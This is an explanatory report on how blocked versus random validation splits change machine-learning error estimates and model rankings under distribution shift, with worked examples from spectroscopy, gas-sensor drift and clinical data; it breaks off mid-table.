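# Blocked and random data splits: how validation design changes which machine-learning model ranks best under distribution shift

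## What a data split measures

A data split divides a set of records into one part for building a predictive model and another for testing it. The test records stand in for the cases the model will face in use, so how researchers choose them determines what the test score measures. Researchers usually choose them at random, and this random split works well when future cases resemble a random draw from the same pool.

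Many datasets are made up of blocks, which are sets of records that share a source of variation, such as a production lot, a growing season, an instrument, a hospital or a person. A model trained on this year's production lots will have to handle next year's, but a random split rarely tests it on a lot that was absent from training. A blocked split always does, because it puts each block entirely in the training set or entirely in the test set. The two methods can produce very different errors for the same model, and they can rank different models first.

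Researchers were testing on held-out data by 1974, when the statistician Stone described a cautious colleague who set aside a random part of his sample and then played "without inhibition with what's left" (quoted in Roberts, Bahn and colleagues, 2017, *Cross-validation strategies for data with temporal, spatial, hierarchical, or phylogenetic structure*). Machine learning adopted the practice on a large scale in the late 1980s. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, trace this to DARPA, the American defence research agency, which had tired of grand promises and wanted to know whether the work it funded was making progress. DARPA set a fixed prediction problem, made training data public and scored contestants on data they had not seen.

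### Training, validation and test data

A supervised model predicts a label $y$ (for example, the protein content of a wheat sample) from inputs $x$ (an optical reading of the same sample). A fitting algorithm sets the model's parameters on the training data. Most algorithms also have hyperparameters, settings such as the depth of a decision tree, which modellers choose by comparing candidates on validation data. They don't use the test data until the end. The outer split sets aside the test data used for the reported score, and the inner split divides the training data for tuning and model selection.

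Some researchers use "validation data" to mean data for tuning and others use it to mean data for the final test, as Collins, Moons and colleagues (2024) point out in the *TRIPOD+AI statement*, a reporting guideline for clinical prediction models. In this report, it means data for tuning.

A loss function $\ell$ turns each prediction into a number, for instance the squared difference between predicted and true protein. The test error of a model $f$ on $n$ test records is the average loss:

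$$\hat R(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f(x_i), y_i)$$

The test error estimates the expected error $R(f) = \mathbb{E}[\ell(f(X),Y)]$, the average loss over an unlimited supply of records. Freiesleben and Zezulka list conditions that together suffice for this estimate: the test data are independent of the model, they are drawn independently from a single distribution, and there are enough of them. The expectation is over the distribution the test records came from, which need not match the distribution of later cases.

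With few records, a single split wastes data and gives a noisy estimate of the error, so modellers often use k-fold cross-validation. They shuffle the records and cut them into $k$ equal parts, or folds (ten is common). They fit the model on all folds but one, compute the losses on the fold they left out, and repeat until every fold has been left out once. The average of all $n$ losses is the cross-validation error. The procedure is called leave-one-out if each fold is a single record, and leave-one-block-out (or leave-one-year-out, leave-one-dataset-out and so on, depending on the block) if each fold is a whole block.

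Even on well-behaved data, cross-validation tends to overstate the error a little, because each of the $k$ models trains on fewer records than the final model will (*Introduction to Machine Learning*, 2024). It estimates the average error of models fitted to many training sets from the same population, rather than the error of the particular model the analyst has fitted. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021) proved in *Cross-validation* that, for ordinary linear regression with Gaussian noise of constant variance, the estimate is statistically independent of the fitted model's true error once the inputs are fixed. The average error is a reasonable target for comparing algorithms, but the usual error bars around the estimate can be much too narrow. In a simulation with 90 records and 1,000 inputs, intervals that should have missed the true error 10% of the time missed it 31% of the time.

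### Exchangeability

A random split relies on exchangeability. A sequence of records $Z_1, \dots, Z_n$ is exchangeable if every reordering has the same joint distribution, meaning that the records were equally likely to turn up in any order. This is weaker than independence. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) gives the example of drawing without replacement from a finite pool. The first card drawn from a shuffled deck changes the odds for the second, but every order of the cards is equally likely.

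A random split assigns records to the training and test sets by shuffling, which makes the records in the two sets exchangeable with each other, whatever the data look like. Shuffling cannot make them exchangeable with the future records on which the model will be used. For example, two samples from one lot of wheat usually resemble each other more than either resembles a sample from an unmeasured lot. Swapping the new sample with one of the old ones changes the pattern of resemblances, so the sequence is not exchangeable, even if all the lots come from one stable population.

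A blocked split requires the lots, rather than the individual records, to be exchangeable with future lots. This is often more plausible, though a steady trend from year to year would violate both assumptions.

### Three kinds of shift

Distribution shift is any difference between the distribution of the training data and that of the data the model is used on. The usual classification of shifts starts from the two ways to factor the joint distribution of inputs and labels, $P(X,Y) = P(Y\mid X)\,P(X) = P(X\mid Y)\,P(Y)$.

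| Name | What changes | What stays fixed | In the wheat example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | $P(X)$, the inputs | $P(Y\mid X)$ | Farmers deliver wheat with higher readings; a given reading still means the same protein |
| Label shift | $P(Y)$, the label frequencies | $P(X\mid Y)$ | A good year brings more high-protein wheat, which gives the same readings as before |
| Concept shift | $P(Y\mid X)$, the relation between inputs and labels | $P(X)$, in the strict definition | The lamp in the instrument ages, and the same reading now means more protein |

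*Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025), a study of models that predict students' answers, calls concept shift perhaps the hardest shift to adapt to, because it changes $P(Y\mid X)$, which a supervised model tries to estimate. Concept shift also seems to be the common kind in tables of measurements. According to *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024), image data mostly shift in their inputs, because people label a picture of a dog consistently wherever it comes from, whereas tabular data often shift in the relation between $X$ and $Y$, because of missing variables and hidden confounders. A season or a lot often stands for several such unrecorded variables.

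Different kinds of shift can also occur together. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (Tasche, 2026) studies the case in which the ratio between the new and the old probability of a record $(x,y)$ is a factor for $x$ times a factor for $y$, which amounts to a label shift followed by a covariate shift. The analysis assumes that anything with probability zero in the old distribution also has probability zero in the new one. New blocks can violate this assumption, for example when the season is an input and next season's value has never occurred before.

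### Deployment error

The quantity that a user of the model cares about is the deployment error, the expected loss over the cases met in use. Brenning and Suesse (2026), in *Aligning Validation with Deployment in Spatial Prediction*, write it and its cross-validation counterpart side by side:

$$R_{\text{deploy}}(f) = \mathbb{E}_{T\sim P_{\text{target}}}[L(T,f)] \qquad R_{\text{CV}}(f) = \mathbb{E}_{T\sim P_{\text{CV}}}[L(T,f)]$$

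Here $T$ is a prediction task and $L(T,f)$ is the loss of model $f$ on it. A task consists of the inputs and a measure of how hard the case is given the training data, such as the distance to the nearest training record. $P_{\text{target}}$ is the distribution of tasks on which the model will be used. $P_{\text{CV}}$ is the distribution of tasks that the split generates, which depends on how people collected the data and how the analyst divided them. The two errors are equal if the two distributions are the same, and otherwise match only by luck.

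Suppose a model's average error is 4 on records from lots it has trained on and 10 on records from new lots. With many records per lot, a random split tests the model almost entirely on familiar lots, so the measured error is about 4. A blocked split tests it only on new lots, so the measured error is 10. The difference of about 6 is the optimism gap, the amount by which the random split underestimates the error on new lots. If 70% of the cases in deployment come from new lots, the deployment error is $0.3 \times 4 + 0.7 \times 10 = 8.2$, which neither split measures.

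A mismatch between the validation data and the prediction task can also make a model's error look too high. Brenning and Suesse mapped nitrogen dioxide across Germany using 503 monitoring stations, half of them in the most densely populated 2% of the country's area. Pollution varies more in cities, so ordinary cross-validation tested the models mainly on urban locations, where prediction is harder. They argue that this overstated the error for a largely rural map, and they correct for it by weighting the validation losses so that the validation distribution matches that of the mapped area.

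### One table, several splits

A small table with invented figures shows how the splits differ in practice. A mill wants to predict protein from an optical reading.

| Record | Season | Lot | Reading | Protein (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2023 | A | 0.42 | 11.8 |
| 2 | 2023 | A | 0.44 | 12.0 |
| 3 | 2023 | B | 0.51 | 12.7 |
| 4 | 2023 | B | 0.50 | 12.6 |
| 5 | 2024 | C | 0.43 | 12.6 |
| 6 | 2024 | C | 0.45 | 12.8 |
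| 7 | 2024 | D | 0.52 | 13.5 |
| 8 | 2024 | D | 0.49 | 13.2 |

Within each season, protein rises by 0.1 points for every 0.01 increase in the reading, but at the same reading it is 0.7 points higher in 2024. One possible model fits a common slope and a separate offset for each season. For a season absent from its training data, it uses the offset it has already fitted.

A random split might hold out records 2, 3, 5 and 8. The model can learn the slope and both offsets from the remaining records, so it predicts all four test records perfectly. Leave-one-lot-out also gives zero error, because when lot C is held out, the model can still learn the 2024 offset from lot D. Leave-one-season-out gives an error of 0.7 on every record. Both of these splits are blocked, so the mill has to specify which column defines the blocks. To estimate how the model will do on the 2025 harvest, it should block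 by season rather than by lot.

In external validation, the mill finishes the model, then tests it on separately collected data and on none of these rows. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* distinguishes temporal validation, usually at the same place at a later time, from geographic validation at another place. Medical researchers sometimes call the two halves of a random split independent datasets. Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, reject that label as a misnomer because both halves come from the same source. They use the term "internal-external cross-validation" for leave-one-block-out validation across hospitals or datasets.

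### Alice and Bob

The right split depends on how the model will be used as well as on the data. *Beyond IID* (2026), which introduces the BeyondArena benchmark for models of tabular data, gives the example of two practitioners with the same table of financial transactions. Alice wants to find past fraudulent transactions for investigators to follow up, while Bob wants to stop fraudulent transactions as they happen.

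Alice can split her data at random because the transactions she needs to classify come from the same historical pool as the ones she trains on. These transactions are not independent, but exchangeability is enough. A split by time would make her model look worse than it is. Bob needs to split by time, with every test transaction later than all the training ones. A random split would let his models train on transactions from the same weeks as the test cases, which would inflate the scores of the models that benefit most from this overlap.

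A random split no longer suits Alice if she trains on this year's investigated cases and then applies the model to next year's backlog, because she is predicting future cases, as Bob is. Bob's split by time does not separate other groups in the data, so the same customer can appear before and after the cut. Whether that matters depends on how many of his future customers will be new.

### Scores and ranks

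A model's score is its error or accuracy on the test data, and its rank is its place among the models being compared. The rank is enough for choosing between models, but deciding whether a model is good enough to use requires the score. A score can be badly wrong even when the ranks are right.

The best-known case comes from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs that was for years the main test of image classifiers. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) repeated the original collection procedure to build new test sets. Freiesleben and Zezulka report that models did about 11% to 14% worse on the recreated data but that their ranking held. On one of the easier new sets, the thirteen leading models each lost between 0.5 and 1.0 percentage points, and none moved by more than one place. However, repeating the same collection procedure is a milder change than a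 new season or a new instrument.

A rank reversal is a case in which model A beats model B under one split and loses to it under another. To summarise how far two whole rankings agree, researchers use a rank correlation, which runs from 1 for identical orders to −1 for exactly reversed ones. Here are five models with invented errors:

| Model | Random-split error | Rank | Blocked-split error | Rank |
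|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 1 | 0.25 | 2 |
| B | 0.12 | 2 | 0.26 | 3 |
| C | 0.15 | 3 | 0.22 | 1 |
| D | 0.18 | 4 | 0.30 | 5 |
| E | 0.20 | 5 | 0.29 | 4 |

Kendall's tau counts pairs. Five models make ten pairs, and the two splits disagree about three of them: A and C, B and C, D and E. Tau is the number of agreements minus the number of disagreements, divided by the number of pairs: $(7-3)/10 = 0.4$. Spearman's rho works from the difference $d$ between each model's two ranks, here 1, 1, 2, 1 and 1 in size. With $m$ models and no ties it is

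$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{m(m^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{6 \times 8}{5 \times 24} = 0.6$$

The two coefficients are on different scales, so a tau of 0.4 in one study and a rho of 0.6 in another may reflect the same amount of disagreement. Both give every place in the ranking equal weight. Tau would be 0.8 if the splits had disagreed only about the order of D and E, or only about first and second place, but only the second disagreement would have led a user relying on the random split to choose the wrong model.

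## How batches, seasons, instruments and lots differ

In the wheat table, a new season added 0.7 points of protein at every reading. Real blocks differ in more complicated ways, and the physical cause determines what kind of shift a new block brings and which split would reveal it. The mill's optical method, near-infrared spectroscopy, is a useful example because researchers have catalogued its errors in detail. In *Factors influencing near infrared spectroscopy analysis of agro-products*, Xu, Xie and Ying (2019) report more than 40 possible sources of error in the surroundings, the sample and the instrument.

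### From a spectrum to a prediction

A near-infrared instrument shines light on a sample and records its spectrum, which is how much light it absorbs at each of many wavelengths. Bonds between hydrogen and carbon, nitrogen or oxygen absorb light in this range, so the spectrum depends on how much water, sugar, starch and protein the sample contains. Because the absorption bands overlap, no single wavelength is enough to measure one of these components. Researchers therefore scan a set of samples, measure the component in each by a slower method, and fit a model that predicts that measurement from the spectrum. For kiwifruit, the model usually predicts dry matter, the percentage of the fruit's weight that is not water, which is a guide to taste. Measuring dry matter directly requires cutting a slice of the fruit and drying it for a day.

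The standard model is partial least squares (PLS). It compresses hundreds of correlated wavelengths into a few weighted sums, called components, which it chooses to vary as closely as possible with the target. It then fits a linear regression to the components, so the finished model is itself one weighted sum:

$$\hat y = b_0 + \sum_k b_k x_k$$

Here $x_k$ is the absorbance at wavelength $k$ and $b_k$ is its weight. The main alternative is the convolutional neural network, which slides short filters along the spectrum and passes the results through further layers. It can fit both curved and straight-line relationships.

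The formula shows how a difference between blocks changes the prediction. If a second instrument reads $\delta_k$ higher at wavelength $k$ for the same fruit, the prediction changes by $\sum_k b_k\delta_k$. Modellers often replace the spectrum with its second derivative. The second derivative of a straight line is zero, so this removes an offset or a tilt across the whole spectrum, but not differences with a more complicated shape.

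### Instruments

Lamps and detectors respond to temperature, and an instrument's wavelength scale can drift. Xu and colleagues describe a study in which the scale drifted by less than 0.1 nanometres over 12 months. A shift of one nanometre moved a kiwifruit model's predictions of dry matter by 7 percentage points. At that rate, a drift of 0.1 nanometres would move them by 0.7 points, more than half the typical error of a good model. Adding small wavelength shifts to the training spectra cut the sensitivity to less than 1.7 points per nanometre.

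When the instrument changes, the same fruit gives a different spectrum, so $P(X\mid Y)$ changes. By Bayes' rule, $P(Y\mid X) = P(X\mid Y)\,P(Y)/P(X)$, so the relation the model has learned, $P(Y\mid X)$, will usually change too. This is concept shift, though not in the strict sense, because the distribution of the spectra, $P(X)$, also changes.

Holding out one instrument tests whether a model works on an instrument absent from its training data, but not how well it will work on a training instrument that has aged by two years. Testing the effect of aging requires data collected from the same instrument in a later period.

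### Seasons

Weather affects a crop's composition, its ripeness at harvest and its temperature when scanned. Some of these effects change only how often each value of the predicted quantity occurs. *Furthering Deep Learning in Near-Infrared Spectroscopy for Fruit Quality Assessment* (Wohlers, 2026) reports that average dry matter in the New Zealand kiwifruit data described below was 16.5% over the first two seasons and 17.5% in the third. If nothing else had changed, this would be label shift.

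Temperature causes larger errors because it changes how water absorbs light. Xu and colleagues cite an experiment in which warming wheat from −10 to 45°C steadily lowered the protein reading, although the protein content had not changed. In another experiment, a 20°C change in apple temperature shifted the predicted soluble solids (mostly sugar) by about 8 degrees Brix. The researchers then scanned the same apples at several temperatures, identified the variation in the spectrum that came from temperature, and removed it, which reduced the error to below 0.3 degrees Brix. A model without such a correction is subject to concept shift whenever fruit temperature differs between seasons and nobody records it.

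The same review describes olive models that predicted oil and moisture well for fruit from new mother trees but failed on fruit from new years. A validation split blocked by tree would have missed that failure. Models that predicted sugar in pineapples likewise failed to transfer between summer and winter.

In *Vis/NIR model development and robustness in prediction of potato dry matter content*, Wang, Yan and colleagues (2023) tested a model on potatoes from a new season and got an error of 3.70 percentage points. Selecting better wavelengths and recalibrating the model with ten of the new potatoes reduced the error to 0.91 points. Such a large gain from so few samples suggests that most of the original error was systematic.

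Results were much better for peaches. The thesis *Impact of various factors on partial least squares model robustness* reports PLS models for 13 peach varieties, built on fruit from 2016 and 2021 and tested on fruit from 2022. Their dry-matter errors were only 0.36 to 0.42 points, and adding data from a third season made no significant difference. The thesis attributes the result to the range of temperatures, growing conditions and stages of development already present in the 2016 fruit. A new year is a hard test only if it brings conditions that the training years lacked.

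### Kiwifruit and mangoes

In *Augmenting NIR Spectra in Deep Regression to Improve Calibration*, Wohlers, McGlone and colleagues (2023) compared PLS with convolutional networks across instruments and seasons. They used 4,956 kiwifruit from two sites about 500 km apart, scanned over three seasons with five handheld devices of the same model. They split the data by date, with training data from March 2017 to 6 March 2019, tuning data from the rest of that March, and 600 test fruit from April 2019.

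The group also tried data augmentation, which adds artificial training examples. They measured how spectra of the same fruit differed between devices, then added random noise with the same pattern to the training spectra. The errors below are root mean square errors (the square root of the average squared error), in percentage points for dry matter and degrees Brix for soluble solids.

| Model | Dry matter, original data | Dry matter, augmented | Soluble solids, original data | Soluble solids, augmented |
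|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLS | 1.20 | 1.16 | 1.33 | 1.37 |
| Shallow network | 19.38 | 1.20 | 1.77 | 1.40 |
| Deep network | 1.28 | 1.22 | 1.72 | 1.29 |

The shallow network's error of 19.38 is larger than the average dry matter of the fruit, so that network had failed to train. Wohlers and colleagues conclude that the networks generally did better than PLS. This was true in their results for soluble solids, where the augmented deep network came first, but PLS came first for dry matter. The winning margin was 0.04 in both cases, which is too small to rank the models reliably on 600 fruit from one month.

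This test was also fairly easy. All five devices appeared in the training data, and the 2019 season had supplied a day of training fruit and all the tuning fruit. In his thesis, Wohlers held out the whole of 2019 and trained on 2,924 fruit from the two earlier years. A network then beat PLS on dry matter (1.11 against 1.42) and soluble solids (1.46 against 1.62). With only 1,000 training fruit, PLS was ahead on soluble solids (1.39 against 1.70). The network's lead can't be attributed to the harder split, because the models had changed too. The new network had only linear layers, which makes it a weighted sum of absorbances like PLS, and Wohlers fixed the number of PLS components at 16.

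The next experiment in the thesis gives a cleaner comparison, because it kept the same models and test year but also left one device out of the training data. With 500 training fruit and all five devices, the network had beaten PLS on dry matter by 1.17 to 1.38. On devices it had not been trained on, its average error rose above 12 points, while PLS showed no comparable increase. The network's training error stayed low, so it had fitted peculiarities of the four devices in its training data. Wohlers prevented this by adding a penalty that pushed the network to represent scans of the same fruit in the same way, whichever device made them. With that penalty, the network beat PLS on unseen devices as well.

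Keeping a device out of training means excluding it from data augmentation as well as from the training scans. In the 2023 paper, the group also trained PLS on the two devices from one site and tested it on the three from the other. With augmentation, the errors for soluble solids were 3.2 to 3.8 degrees Brix when the noise pattern came only from other devices. They fell to between 1.2 and 1.5 when the pattern was partly based on the test devices, even though none of their scans were in the training set. Part of that gap came from tuning on familiar devices, which favoured 86 components. With 30 components, the error on two of the three unseen devices was about 1.3 even when the test devices had not contributed to the noise pattern.

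The mango data have the opposite structure, with 4,675 fruit of ten varieties measured over four seasons on a single device. When the data were split by time, the shallow network with augmentation beat PLS, and the deep network did slightly worse than PLS. Wohlers's thesis gives an error of 1.01 points for PLS and 0.87 for a support vector machine, a model that can fit curved relationships. These results come from later fruit measured on the same instrument, so they don't show how the models would perform on a second device.

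### Batches and the gas-sensor data

A batch is a set of samples that a laboratory processes together, with the same reagents, staff and calibration, usually on one day. A slightly stronger bottle of reagent changes the signal from every sample in the batch, whatever the sample contains, which causes concept shift. If the laboratory also handles more of one class on some days, label shift occurs too. Holding out a batch tests whether the model works on samples processed on another day.

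Whole batches can be held out only if the data record which batch each sample came from. Siwek, Grzywacz and Tran (2026), in *Feature Space Novelty Detection for Open-Set Recognition of Root-Pathogen Volatiles*, trained an electronic nose (an array of gas sensors) to recognise root diseases of oak seedlings. They grew five cultures of each pathogen on five consecutive days and took about 66 readings from each culture. The data file did not record which culture each reading came from, so they could hold out only contiguous stretches of the file. Accuracy was 99% to 100%, but they warn readers not to take this as an estimate of accuracy on a newly grown culture.

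The best-known data for directly comparing random and batch-wise evaluation come from metal-oxide gas sensors. In these sensors, the gas reacts with oxygen on a heated surface and changes the sensor's electrical resistance. Contamination and ageing alter the surface, so the response drifts. Vergara, Vembu and colleagues (2012), in *Chemical gas sensor drift compensation using classifier ensembles*, exposed one array of 16 sensors to six gases over three years and found that drift made their classifiers worse. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Gas Sensor Array Drift Dataset* (2012) groups the 13,910 measurements into ten batches in order of time. The batches come from different periods of one instrument's use, so holding one out mostly tests ageing. Within any single batch, ten-fold cross-validation gives an accuracy of at least 98.9%.

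In *AutoML for Multi-Class Anomaly Compensation of Sensor Drift*, Schaller, Kruse and colleagues (2025) scored six models both by ten-fold cross-validation over all the data and by training on the first five batches and testing on the last five. They used the F1 score, which combines the share of a model's detections that are correct with the share of true cases it finds, and has a maximum of 1.

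| Model | Ten-fold F1 | Later-batch F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Automatically built ensemble (their own) | 0.99 | 0.76 |
| Random forest | 0.98 | 0.56 |
| Support vector machine | 0.98 | 0.43 |
| Drift ensemble of Vergara and colleagues | 0.98 | 0.29 |
| Decision tree | 0.97 | 0.40 |
| Logistic regression | 0.95 | 0.50 |

The same model ranked first in cross-validation and on the later batches, but much of the order below it changed. Logistic regression rose from last to third. The drift ensemble, whose designers had reported that it coped well with drift, fell from a tie for second to last. Cross-validation separated 12 of the 15 pairs of models, and four of those pairs switched order on the later batches.

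Drift does not explain the whole fall in the scores. The later-batch models trained on 3,633 measurements, against about 12,500 in each round of cross-validation, and Schaller and colleagues did not run a random split with the smaller number. Siwek and colleagues used the same data but trained on nine batches and tested on the tenth, rotating the held-out batch, and got accuracies of 0.85 to 0.89. Their task was slightly different because they withheld one gas each time, but one would expect a smaller loss when the training data include more measurements and, for most batches, periods both before and after the test.

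The batches also differ in more than sensor age. *Anchor PCA* (2026) shows that the mix of gases varies from batch to batch, which is label shift, and three of the ten batches contain no toluene. To isolate drift, *Anytime-valid goodness-of-fit test by e-spacings* (2026) defines it as a change in the distribution of the sensor response after controlling for recorded factors such as the gas and its concentration. *Nonparametric Change-Point Detection and Inference for High-Dimensional Distributions* (2026) adjusted for concentration and still detected all nine boundaries between batches, so the sensor response did change. However, it cautions against attributing the changes to ageing alone, because the range of concentrations also differs between batches.

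Newer work on electronic noses takes more account of time. *Breath-Dx* (2026), a benchmark for detecting disease from breath, keeps whole weeks out of training because random cross-validation mixes samples taken close together in time, which hides drift. Wörner, Eimler and Pein-Hackelbusch (2025), in *Long-term drift behavior in metal oxide gas sensor arrays*, collected a 12-month dataset, partly because some older datasets lacked experimental detail.

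### Lots

A lot is a quantity of raw material from one source, such as a truckload of wheat from one farm. Variety, soil and growing methods are the same within a lot and differ between lots. In the kiwifruit data, pickers generally took five fruit from each vine. Wohlers and colleagues report large differences between vines, possibly because of fruit shape, core size or skin hairiness. These features can change how light travels through a fruit without changing its dry matter.

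Some lots are much harder to predict than others. When Wang and colleagues tested their potato models on three other varieties, the errors were 1.14, 2.54 and 4.18 points, so a test on only one of them could have made the models look much better or much worse. As with the new season, ten samples of each variety were enough to bring all three errors close to 1 point or below.

Any kind of shift can occur between lots. A lot with sweeter fruit brings label shift, and one with hairier skin brings concept shift. Concept shift also arises when the model has to predict something that the spectrum only partly reflects. Wohlers cites evidence that kiwifruit from different growers, places and harvest dates keep for different lengths of time even when the fruit are otherwise similar, so two lots with matching spectra could have different storage lives. Holding out a lot tests the model on a new supplier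 or delivery under otherwise familiar conditions.

### Nested and crossed blocks

Most datasets have several kinds of block. Blocks are nested when each smaller block belongs to only one larger block, the way each lot of wheat belongs to one season. They are crossed when every combination occurs, such as when a mill uses both of its instruments in every season.

If lots are nested in seasons, holding out a season also holds out all its lots, so the model is tested on a new season and new lots together. Holding out a lot leaves the season's other lots in the training data, which is why leave-one-lot-out gave the mill an error of zero. If instruments and seasons are crossed, holding out an instrument leaves every season in the training data, and vice versa. Testing on a new instrument in a new season requires holding out both.

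Crossed blocks also make it possible to tell causes apart. Suppose a model's average error for instrument $i$ in season $s$ is the sum of a constant, an instrument effect and a season effect:

$$m_{is} = \mu + a_i + c_s$$

The mill uses its old instrument (1) throughout 2024 and its new one (2) throughout 2025. The difference between the two years is

$$m_{22} - m_{11} = (a_2 - a_1) + (c_2 - c_1)$$

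The difference gives one equation with two unknowns, the effect of the instrument and the effect of the season. A difference of 0.9 points could come entirely from the instrument, entirely from the season, or from both in any proportion. More samples from the same two combinations of instrument and season would measure the difference more precisely, but they wouldn't show how much each contributed.

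The solution is to scan some of the 2025 wheat with the old instrument as well:

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Old instrument | 0.0 | 0.6 |
| New instrument | not measured | 0.9 |

Comparing the values in the top row gives a season effect of 0.6 points, and comparing those in the right-hand column gives an instrument effect of 0.3 points. This assumes that the two instruments differ by the same amount in every season. The mill could check that by scanning stored 2024 samples with the new instrument.

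Without those extra scans, leave-one-season-out and leave-one-instrument-out are the same split. If the mill keeps the new instrument for 2026, it needs to know the error for a new season on a familiar instrument. It can only measure the error when both are new, which is probably too high.

The kiwifruit data changed from one structure to the other between 2017 and 2019. According to the counts in Wohlers's thesis, one device from each site's set scanned the same 1,089 fruit in 2017, so differences between those two devices can be separated from differences between the sites. In 2019 each device stayed at one site, and no fruit was scanned by devices from both sites. Wohlers and colleagues warn that a model could then use device-specific patterns in the scans to identify the site, and predict dry matter partly from the site.

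Repeated testing helps when a full crossing is impractical. For another gas dataset in the UCI Machine Learning Repository, researchers built five copies of one sensor unit and tested one copy per day under 40 gas conditions. Any comparison between units therefore also compares different days. But the 640 recordings amount to 16 days of testing, about three per unit, so an analyst can estimate how much a unit varies from day to day and check whether the differences between units are larger.

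The problem is worst when the blocks coincide with the labels. *Drift in a popular metal oxide sensor dataset reveals limitations* examines wind-tunnel sensor recordings that Vergara and colleagues published in 2013. They had recorded the different gases in separate periods, and the sensors' baseline drifted between periods, so the signal before a gas was released was largely enough to identify it. Subtracting the baseline did not solve the problem, because some short-term drift remained. A blocked split does not solve it either, because if a gas appears in only one period, holding out that period removes every example of the gas from training.

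## How random splits reward recognising the block

A model that recognised the wind-tunnel gases by the sensors' drifting baseline would score well on a random split and fail in a new period. Blocks can inflate a random-split score in three ways. The test set may contain near-copies of training records, a record's block may predict its label, or the model may learn each block's average and use it in its predictions.

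### Near-duplicate records

Sensors usually produce one long stream of readings, which researchers cut into windows of equal length. If each window contains $L$ samples and starts $s$ samples after the previous one, with $s$ smaller than $L$, the share of content that two neighbouring windows have in common is

$$\frac{L-s}{L}$$

Platte, Thomanek and colleagues (2026) give this formula in *Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift*, a study of smartphones that locate themselves in a mine from local distortions of the Earth's magnetic field. Their longest windows contained 700 samples, or 14 seconds of walking, and their shortest step between windows was one sample. With those settings, neighbouring windows share 699 of their 700 samples, or 99.86%.

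A random split scatters these windows across the training and test sets. If 80% of them go into training, the chance that both neighbours of a test window are also in the test set is $0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.04$, so 96% of test windows have at least one near-copy in the training data. A model can then score well by finding the most similar training window and repeating its label, but this would not work on data from a walk through the mine a week later.

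Platte and colleagues measured the effect by changing the step and keeping all other settings the same. Their score was precision, the share of predictions for a location that are correct, averaged over locations. Raising the step from 2 samples to 20 lowered the random-split score by a median of 0.042, and raising it from 2 to 100 lowered it by 0.256. Part of the loss comes from having less training data, because a step of 100 yields only a fiftieth as many windows as a step of 2, and the experiment does not separate this part from the rest.

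Duplicates can also change a ranking, because some models gain more from them than others. In *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, Roth (2026) ran experiments on a collection of 2,047 tabular datasets, and one experiment put copies of test rows into the training data. At a duplication rate of 10%, naive Bayes (a simple probability model) gained the least, followed by logistic regression, boosted trees, random forests, nearest neighbours and single decision trees. The order runs roughly from models that can only fit broad patterns to models that can fit individual records. The effect was three times as large for decision trees as for naive Bayes (1.11 against 0.37), measured as the average gain divided by its standard deviation across datasets.

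When windows come from patients, a random split gives models another advantage besides the overlap, because the training data include other windows from the same person. *Repeated-Measure Leakage, Distribution Shift, and Reliability under Partial Observation* (Subramanian, 2026) separated these two advantages using recordings of the forces under people's feet as they walked. The data cover 165 people, 93 of them with Parkinson's disease, and yield 51,129 windows. Each model receives 1.28 seconds of signal and predicts a 0.32-second stretch that begins 0.16 seconds later.

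The windows start 0.64 seconds apart, so neighbouring inputs share half their samples. The samples a model must predict for one window also lie entirely inside the input of the next. If that next window is in the training set, the model has already trained on the correct answer, although as an input rather than a target.

Subramanian compared a random split of the windows with two stricter splits. One cut each recording into consecutive stretches with gaps between them, so the training and test sets shared recordings and patients but no samples. The other held out all the data from some patients. The errors below are average squared errors divided by the variance of the training signal, so a model that always predicted the average would have an error of about 1.

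| Model | Random windows | No shared samples | New patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network (GRU) | 0.123 | 0.139 | 0.196 |
| Transformer | 0.144 | 0.160 | 0.176 |
| Plain neural network (MLP) | 0.146 | 0.157 | 0.176 |
| Ridge regression | 0.217 | 0.225 | 0.246 |
| Repeat the last observed value | 2.922 | 2.921 | 2.932 |

Removing the overlap accounts for 23% of the total increase in error for the recurrent network and 49% for the transformer, with the other two trained models in between. The rest of the increase appears only when the patients are new. The method in the last row serves as a control because it has no parameters to fit and so can't benefit from familiar data. Its error hardly changes.

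The recurrent network had the lowest error on random windows, both before and after Subramanian removed the overlap. On new patients it had a higher error than the transformer and the plain network. Repeating the new-patient test with three random seeds gave the same result, with an error of 0.198 for the recurrent network and 0.177 for each of the other two. An analyst who removed the overlap but kept the same patients in both sets would still have chosen the wrong model for new patients.

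### Block identity as a stand-in for the label

A model can predict a record's label by identifying the block it comes from and choosing that block's most common class. This can work when the inputs reveal the block and the proportions of the classes differ between blocks.

Medical data often meet the second condition in an extreme form, because all of a person's recordings carry the same diagnosis. *Quantifying Methodological Inflation in Clinical Machine Learning* (2026) examines how well Parkinson's disease can be detected from voice recordings. It uses the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen positive case higher than a randomly chosen negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The AUC was 0.892 when the recordings were assigned to folds at random and 0.693 when all of a person's recordings stayed in the same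 fold. The size of the drop is uncertain, because some test folds contained only one or two healthy people. In a closely related comparison, based on the average of the fold scores, the 95% interval for the difference ran from −0.02 to 0.37.

Laboratory batches and hospitals can have the same effect. Wan, Weinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Machine learning enables detection of early-stage colorectal cancer by whole-genome sequencing*, tested for cancer using fragments of DNA in blood plasma. Their 546 samples from patients with colorectal cancer and 271 from people without it came from institutions and commercial biobanks in three countries. They counted the DNA fragments that matched each gene in each sample and trained a classifier on the counts.

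Before testing the DNA classifier, they checked how well they could predict cancer without any DNA data. They trained models on a single background fact, such as the laboratory batch number, first in random folds and then in folds designed to control for that fact. Batch folds kept batches whole, and date folds grouped samples by when the laboratory processed them. To control for institution, they kept batches whole and discarded samples to balance the sources. The last column of the table gives the DNA classifier's AUC in the same controlled folds, compared with 0.92 in random folds.

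| Background fact | Fact alone, random folds | Fact alone, controlled folds | DNA classifier, controlled folds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch | 0.72 | 0.50 | 0.91 |
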